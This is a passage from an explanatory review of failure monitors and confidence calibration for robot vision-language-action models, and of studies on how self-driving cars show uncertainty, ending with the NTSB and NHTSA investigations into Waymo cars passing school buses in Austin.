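The researchers compared MIND with a similar monitor that uses the original activations without separating them into features. They measured both by AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The percentages in brackets are the share of successful attempts that set off an alarm.

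| Model and task | Named features | Unseparated activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, four tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |

The two π0.5 scores are a tie, because their 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Half the false alarms means about 3 instead of 5 in the test's 88 successful attempts. MIND also caught about three more of the 77 failures (99% compared with 95%). These results better support the conclusion that the researchers could use readable features without losing accuracy.

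However, the π0.5 result comes from a version of MIND that replaces the weighted sum with a tree-based model, so the exact split does not apply to that score. It also does not apply to a combined version that raised OpenVLA's results to 0.93 on Object tasks and 0.97 on Goal tasks. An engineer who wants the exact split may have to accept a less accurate alarm.

LingBot-VLA's scores are low partly because of how the researchers tested it. Its failed attempts always ran to the time limit, so a monitor could have recognised them by their length. To prevent this, the researchers scored only the first 8 frames of pot lifting and the first 6 of bell pressing. In 58 of the 91 failures to lift the pot, both arms had grasped it and the problem came after those frames.

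### How early the alarm comes

For π0.5, MIND's alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 steps using the unseparated activations. For OpenVLA, the median delay was 17 to 28 steps. MIND therefore mostly detects failures in progress and predicts only that the attempt will not recover. This can still be useful because a simple rule that flags unusually long attempts was slower, taking 49 to 158 steps.

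The measured delay between a failure and its alarm depends on how the researchers define the start of the failure. If the robot drops an object, the failure starts at the last drop. If it never reaches some stage, such as grasping the bowl, the failure starts when 90% of successful attempts had reached that stage. When both apply, the earlier moment counts. Suppose the gripper closes too early at step 40 and never grasps the bowl, which 90% of successful attempts have grasped by step 60. An alarm at step 70 would count as 10 steps late, although the mistake happened 30 steps before it.

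Other teams try to give warnings sooner. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for failures already under way with a second network that predicts where a proposed action would lead before the robot carries it out.

### Two tasks on a physical robot

Ahmed and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a Franka Panda arm with a six-joint hand. The robot failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack two cups inside a third.

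The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 for the stove and 0.60 for the cups, and the 95% intervals were so wide that both results could be due to chance. Using the unseparated activations gave similar scores of 0.74 and 0.61.

The best variant for each task did better. On the stove task, it scored 0.84 and caught 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. On the cups, a different variant scored 0.70 and caught 8 of the 14 failures, again with one false alarm. The researchers designed the variants in advance but picked the best one for each task from the results, so these scores are probably too high. The combined version that did well on OpenVLA scored only 0.68 on the stove and 0.43 on the cups.

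The researchers blame the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. To check whether the small number of attempts was the problem, they fitted the monitor to only that many OpenVLA recordings. The AUROC remained between 0.86 and 1.00, which makes the number of attempts a less likely explanation, although the features and their names still came from the full set.

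### Reports that match the record but miss the fault

After an alarm, a language model turns MIND's record into a short report that may use only the concepts on the list. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placing and motion matched the record.

The reports were much worse at identifying the type of failure. They were right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right for 16. On the stove task, they were right in 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could score. They often confused never grasping the lid with failing to place it, because features for holding the lid fired briefly when the robot's hand was empty.

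A report can therefore match the record and still lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault. The researchers attribute this to the list of concepts, which lacks some of the stages needed to tell one failure from another.

### Are most features memories of particular recordings?

A monitor is of little use in a new kitchen if its features respond only to scenes from the training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) classified most features as memorised in this way, including 97% of those in a π0.5 model trained on simulated table-top tasks and 99.6% of those in OpenVLA. The share was lower, at 89%, in a π0.5 model trained on more varied recordings of real robots.

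A few features were general. One was active whenever the gripper was above its target, and increasing its activation made the arm hover over objects without picking them up. But many other features with a clear meaning had little effect or an unpredictable one.

The classification of features as general or memorised is rough. Swann and colleagues trained their classifier on 30 features they had labelled by hand. A feature is more likely to be classified as general if it switches on several times per attempt and appears in many attempts. One feature, which probably represents the arm's starting position, appeared in 73% of attempts but only once in each, so it was classified as memorised. Another responded to lids of all kinds in different scenes, but lids were too rare in the data for it to be classified as general. The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimated the number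 of general features.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result depends on how the features are fitted. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations across each frame before training the autoencoder. For π0.5, a frame has 768 image positions plus the words, so a fact encoded at a single position contributes little more than a thousandth of the average. MIND's autoencoder processes each position separately, so it can detect such a fact at full strength. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives this some support, finding that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, π0.5 needs the separate positions, while another model, SmolVLA, works equally well with averages.

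But nobody has shown that averaging explains the disagreement. MIND also uses four times as many features relative to the layer's width and a different test of generality. Its researchers did not rerun it with averaged activations. Swann and colleagues tried a version that kept words separate and found its features harder to interpret, but they still merged all the patches of an image, so they did not test MIND's approach.

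The OpenVLA counts are also closer than the argument suggests. Swann and colleagues classified 42 of 9,389 features (0.45%) as general, and at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features (0.36%) kept their names at new starting positions. The rest could be memorised, or they could represent general facts that were not on the list of concepts. MIND gives good evidence that one layer of OpenVLA contains a few dozen useful features, which may be enough for a monitor, but it does not show that most features are general.

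### Detectors that give a score without a reason

*SAFE* (2025) also uses internal activations, but trains a small network to turn them into a single failure score. The network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks so that it can monitor tasks it was not trained on. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, failed attempts at different tasks end up in the same region. One attempt moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

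The paper compares it with detectors that use uncertainty in the model's output. The simplest uses the probability of the least probable part of the chosen action. Another samples ten actions and measures how much they differ, much as an ensemble measures disagreement between networks. STAC checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap in time. The figures below are AUROC on tasks the detectors had not been trained on.

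| Detector | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable part of the action | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| STAC | Not applicable | 0.85 |
| Distance from stored activations | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SAFE (the better of two versions) | 0.73 | 0.84 |

For OpenVLA, output probability predicts failure hardly better than guessing. A model can give a high probability to an action that will fail, and it may look uncertain when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. Detectors based on activations do better, but SAFE's trained network improves little on a simple comparison with stored examples. SAFE's practical advantage over STAC is speed, since it takes less than a millisecond, while STAC's sampling of ten actions more than doubles π0-FAST's computing time.

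The accuracy of consistency checks can also vary widely between tests. In two tests of a model called X-VLA, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that STAC, a consistency check, had a weighted accuracy of 0.42 in one and 0.99 in the other, while the paper's own detector scored 0.94 in both.

These scores are not directly comparable with MIND's 0.991 for π0.5, which comes from new arrangements of objects in tasks that MIND had already used. Ahmed and colleagues did not test SAFE on their recordings. MIND also gives the operator a list of named contributions, whereas SAFE shows only that the score is high.

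### An alarm score is not a probability of failure

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls a robot well calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor gave every failed attempt a score of 0.02 and every successful one 0.01, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but neither score would be the probability of failure. *CalVLA* (2026) makes the same distinction for a method that trains a model to be less confident in attempts that will fail.

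MIND's score is not a calibrated probability. MIND fits the score to individual frames, leaves out the early part of failed attempts, and chooses a threshold to limit false alarms. It does not report how often attempts with a given score failed.

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees that no more than a chosen share of successful attempts, such as 5%, will set off an alarm. The guarantee requires new attempts to resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar task. Even when the guarantee holds, the chance that an alarm is right depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the detector catches 90% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts fail, it will raise 45 correct alarms and up to 48 false ones, so an alarm may be right only about half the time. If 500 fail, it will raise 450 correct alarms and at most 25 false ones.

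Engineers can convert a score into a probability if they have enough attempts with known outcomes. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to predict a random string of +1s and −1s assigned to each moment in successful demonstrations. For n similar moments, the best prediction is the average of their random labels, and its expected square is 1/n. That is 0.25 for 4 similar moments and 0.01 for 100, so a high score means the robot is in a situation the demonstrations rarely covered. Platt scaling then fits a curve that converts the score into a probability of success, using a small set of successful and failed attempts.

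In simulation, the robot completed more tasks when it handed over to an expert whenever its confidence was low than when it never asked for help. An expert would probably have helped at random moments too, so comparing these handovers with randomly timed ones would test the confidence estimate better. The probability also depends on the attempts used to scale it. If the robot moves to a kitchen where it fails twice as often, engineers will need new recordings to check whether a predicted 80% still matches the observed rate.

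## What people do when a car shows its uncertainty

A confidence score on a car's screen is useful only if it helps people judge when to rely on the car. CW-Net's online experiment measured only whether explanations persuade people. Researchers testing displays of uncertainty have mostly asked people how they feel about the car, and fewer have measured whether people take over when they should.

### Twelve ways to draw a predicted path

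Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, describe two online experiments by researchers at Ulm University. In the first, 280 people in the United States each watched one two-minute video of a simulated ride through a busy city. Shapes drawn on the road showed where the car expected other vehicles to go and where it planned to go itself. The researchers varied three properties:

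- **Shape:** a single line, two lines marking the vehicle's edges, or a widening cone.
- **Colour:** a gradient from blue (certain) near the vehicle to red (uncertain) at the far end, or plain white.
- **Transparency:** a path that faded out as certainty fell, or one that stayed solid.

This gave 12 displays, and a thirteenth group saw no paths. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the car, how safe they felt and how much mental effort the ride took. They also rated their situation awareness, meaning how well they understood what was nearby and what would probably happen next.

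The displays had no significant effect on trust, perceived safety or mental effort. Mental effort averaged less than 4 on a 20-point scale for every display. Fading made the scene harder to understand (13.1 compared with 13.9 on one part of the awareness questionnaire). The single line scored 14.4 on the same measure, and the other two shapes scored about 12.9.

Colley and colleagues write in their abstract that colour conveyed uncertainty best, but their results offer little support for this. Colour by itself had no significant effect on any measure and mattered only in combination with the other properties. For example, it made the scene less demanding when the paths were solid. They chose the coloured line for their second experiment partly because earlier research had favoured colour. They had only 19 to 24 people per display, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between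 two displays.

The colours also gave passengers very little information. The simulated car predicted everything perfectly, and every path changed from blue to red along its length. The colours could show that predictions were less certain further into the future, but not that they were less certain for one vehicle than for another.

### Higher ratings for the same driving

For the second experiment, Colley and colleagues recorded a drive in a real prototype and ran prediction and planning software on the data. They divided 238 new participants into four groups, which saw the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both, or neither. The colours now came from the software's own uncertainty estimates.

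| Measure | Added display | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Car's own path | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Clarity of what the car will do next (1 to 7) | Car's own path | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| Quality of braking and acceleration (1 to 7) | Other vehicles' paths | 5.24 | 5.67 |
| Quality of steering (1 to 7) | Other vehicles' paths | 5.51 | 5.93 |

All four differences were statistically significant but fairly small. The rise in trust was about a third of the typical spread between people, and trust did not differ significantly when all four groups were compared at once. Neither display significantly changed mental effort. According to the abstract, showing other vehicles' paths made people feel safer, but the effect on perceived safety was not significant in the reported tests.

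The ratings of braking and steering are the most informative, because all four videos showed the same driving. The researchers drove the car manually to leave more computing power for recording, and calculated the planned paths afterwards. Seeing other vehicles' predicted paths therefore led people to rate the same driving more highly.

This could still be reasonable if the display had shown people that the software was good at anticipating traffic, but those who saw the predictions did not rate the car's ability to predict other vehicles any higher. The prediction network also had a miss rate of 63% on a standard test, so many of the lines probably ended in the wrong place.

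The display also left out some of the uncertainty. The network produced six possible paths for each vehicle and a probability for each path, but the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. If the network gave "straight on" 40% and "turns left" 35%, a passenger would see only the straight line.

All participants watched the same system, so the experiment could not test whether people would trust a worse one less. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that this would require systems of different ability. All the paths were also coloured, so the experiment could not separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of showing a path. One participant said the colours on the car's own path made them doubt that it could drive, which may have been a sensible reaction.

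### What people want explained

Passengers may care more about what the car has noticed than about how sure it is. For *I Drive — You Trust* (2019), Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues interviewed eight people and then tested an explanation screen on 16. The screen could show nine elements, including the route, the sensors' range, detected objects and predicted movements. Detected objects and their predicted movements mattered most for understanding why the car had behaved unexpectedly. Participants' situation awareness rose after they saw the explanation. None of the nine elements was a confidence level, so we can't tell from this study whether people want one.

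Wiegand and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Koo and colleagues on messages to drivers. Drivers performed poorly when the message described only what the car was doing, and better when it gave only the reason. They drove most safely when it gave both, but they also had more negative feelings, so a designer who chose the most pleasant message would have rejected the safest one.

Asking people how certain they feel can also be misleading. *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles* reports that passengers' certainty and uncertainty are not exact opposites. A display might reduce a passenger's uncertainty without increasing their certainty by the same amount, and a single scale from "uncertain" to "certain" would not show the difference.

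### Do drivers take over sooner?

Two older experiments suggest that showing uncertainty can help drivers take over, whether it raises or lowers their trust in the car. Colley and colleagues report that Beller and colleagues displayed a symbol with human features when the automation reached its limits. Drivers took over with more time left before a collision and trusted the car more. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how certain the car was. Drivers again took over sooner but trusted the car less.

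Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an interface that showed drivers in a simulator the automation's limits. The interface encouraged drivers to pay an appropriate level of attention and increased their trust, but only in some contexts.

A silent failure, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning, is a harder test. The car cannot show uncertainty about a pedestrian it has not detected, so the driver has to notice that the pedestrian is missing from the display. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a driving simulator. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Each driver had one of four versions of the display, which overlaid the road ahead with boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both, or nothing. During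 a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran straight through it.

Showing only boxes raised drivers' situation awareness by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale compared with no display. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the car's planned path reported 0.45 points less awareness than those who saw only boxes, perhaps because the fuller display was distracting. Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and showing both raised it by 20.8, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91.

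Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the success rate did not differ significantly between displays. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which made a successful takeover more likely. In their model, this indirect benefit is 0.33 units for the planned path, but the path's remaining direct effect is −0.34, so the total is about zero. The total for the boxes is 0.44. Both totals are very uncertain because the direct effects are.

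The indirect benefit is also doubtful because drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian would probably remember being more alert than one who had not reacted.

More worryingly, drivers who had seen the planned path trusted the car more than those who had seen nothing, even though they rated their trust just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. With 12 drivers per display, the size of the effect is uncertain. The displays that raised trust most did not produce significantly more successful takeovers, which weakens the case that drivers were reasonable to think better of a car whose display reveals its mistakes in time.

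### Why higher trust is the wrong goal

Many experiments treat a rise in trust as a success. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists improved trust and perceived usefulness among the main findings for its most detailed display. But *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research in which drivers with higher trust took longer to take over or did nothing. The distracted operator in Tempe illustrates the danger of relying too much on a system.

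People should trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* calls trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. It counts distrust of a car that drives safely and legally as poor calibration. The table uses invented numbers to show the four possible outcomes for 100 decisions, 10 of which the car gets wrong.

| Outcome | No display | Display A | Display B |
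|---|---|---|---|
| Car right, person relies on it | 81 | 87 | 81 |
| Car right, person steps in needlessly | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Car wrong, person relies on it | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Car wrong, person steps in | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Display A increases reliance on the car from 86 decisions to 95. People also make more good decisions, 89 instead of 86, because the car is usually right. But they miss eight of the car's ten mistakes instead of five. With Display B, reliance falls to 82 decisions and people miss only one mistake. Display A would probably score higher on a questionnaire about trust.

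An experiment can fill in such a table only if it includes cases where the car is right and cases where it is wrong, and records what people did in each. The Ulm experiments had no takeovers, and Wang and colleagues' six test events were all failures.

The confidence a car shows also has to match what it does. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car signalled its confidence by braking unevenly. People preferred the percentage, and viewed the car more positively when its confidence was high.

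The car stopped every time, so crossing when it showed 20% was as safe as crossing when it showed 90%. The lower number made people more wary without helping them predict the car's behaviour. A car that showed 90% and then failed to stop would be more dangerous, because the number would encourage people to step out. The comparison with uneven braking is also not quite fair, since the car braked smoothly whenever it showed a number, and people may simply have preferred smooth braking.

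People adjust their trust through experience, but the change does not always last. In a simulator study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers' trust fell immediately after the automation failed and then fully recovered. They stopped their extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended. This is reasonable if the cause has gone, but if the fault can recur, drivers need a reminder from the display when the car is next in similar conditions.

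### A school bus in Austin

Driverless cars can also pass their uncertainty to a person far away. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

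An empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a message to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, asking "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed, and nobody crashed.

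Until that answer, the car had handled its uncertainty much better than Uber's did in Tempe. It stopped, stayed where it was and asked a relevant question. The person's answer was wrong, and the car relied on it.

The question may have made a mistake more likely because it combined two: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could be an answer to either, so an engineer reading the log could not tell which one the worker had got wrong. The preliminary report does not specify what images the worker saw, how long the worker had to answer or whether "not sure" was an option. The four vehicles that had already driven past might also have suggested that the bus was not loading, if the worker could see them.

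It also omits how confident the car was before asking, which affects how likely the answer was to be correct. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 similar stops, the signals would be active in 900, and workers would wrongly answer "No" in 45 of those. They would correctly answer "No" in 95 of the other 100. About a third of the "No" answers (45 of 140) would therefore be wrong. If the car had been only 50% sure, 5% of the "No" answers would be wrong.

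Even 5% is a high risk when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A car could stay put, or ask a second worker, whenever the first tells it to drive on despite strong evidence from its sensors that it shouldn't. The worker's screen could also show that evidence, for example by outlining the stop arm in the camera image. But displaying the car's guess could make workers complacent if it is usually correct.

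Unlike in Tempe, investigators have a record of the scene that did not come from the company under investigation, because the school bus carried several external cameras, including some on the stop arms.

### The federal investigations

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for a different fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that cars stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks later. The earlier fix would not necessarily stop a car from acting on a wrong answer.

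In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query replaces an evaluation the agency opened in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

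NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix. The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. For example, ten incidents a month for two months would make 20, while three a month for eight months would make 24, despite a 70% fall in the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

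The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. It has since added an incident from March 25 to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, wrote when the investigation began in January 2026 that a detailed report would take one to two years. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

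Both agencies are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. The NTSB says the child reported minor injuries. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance workers.
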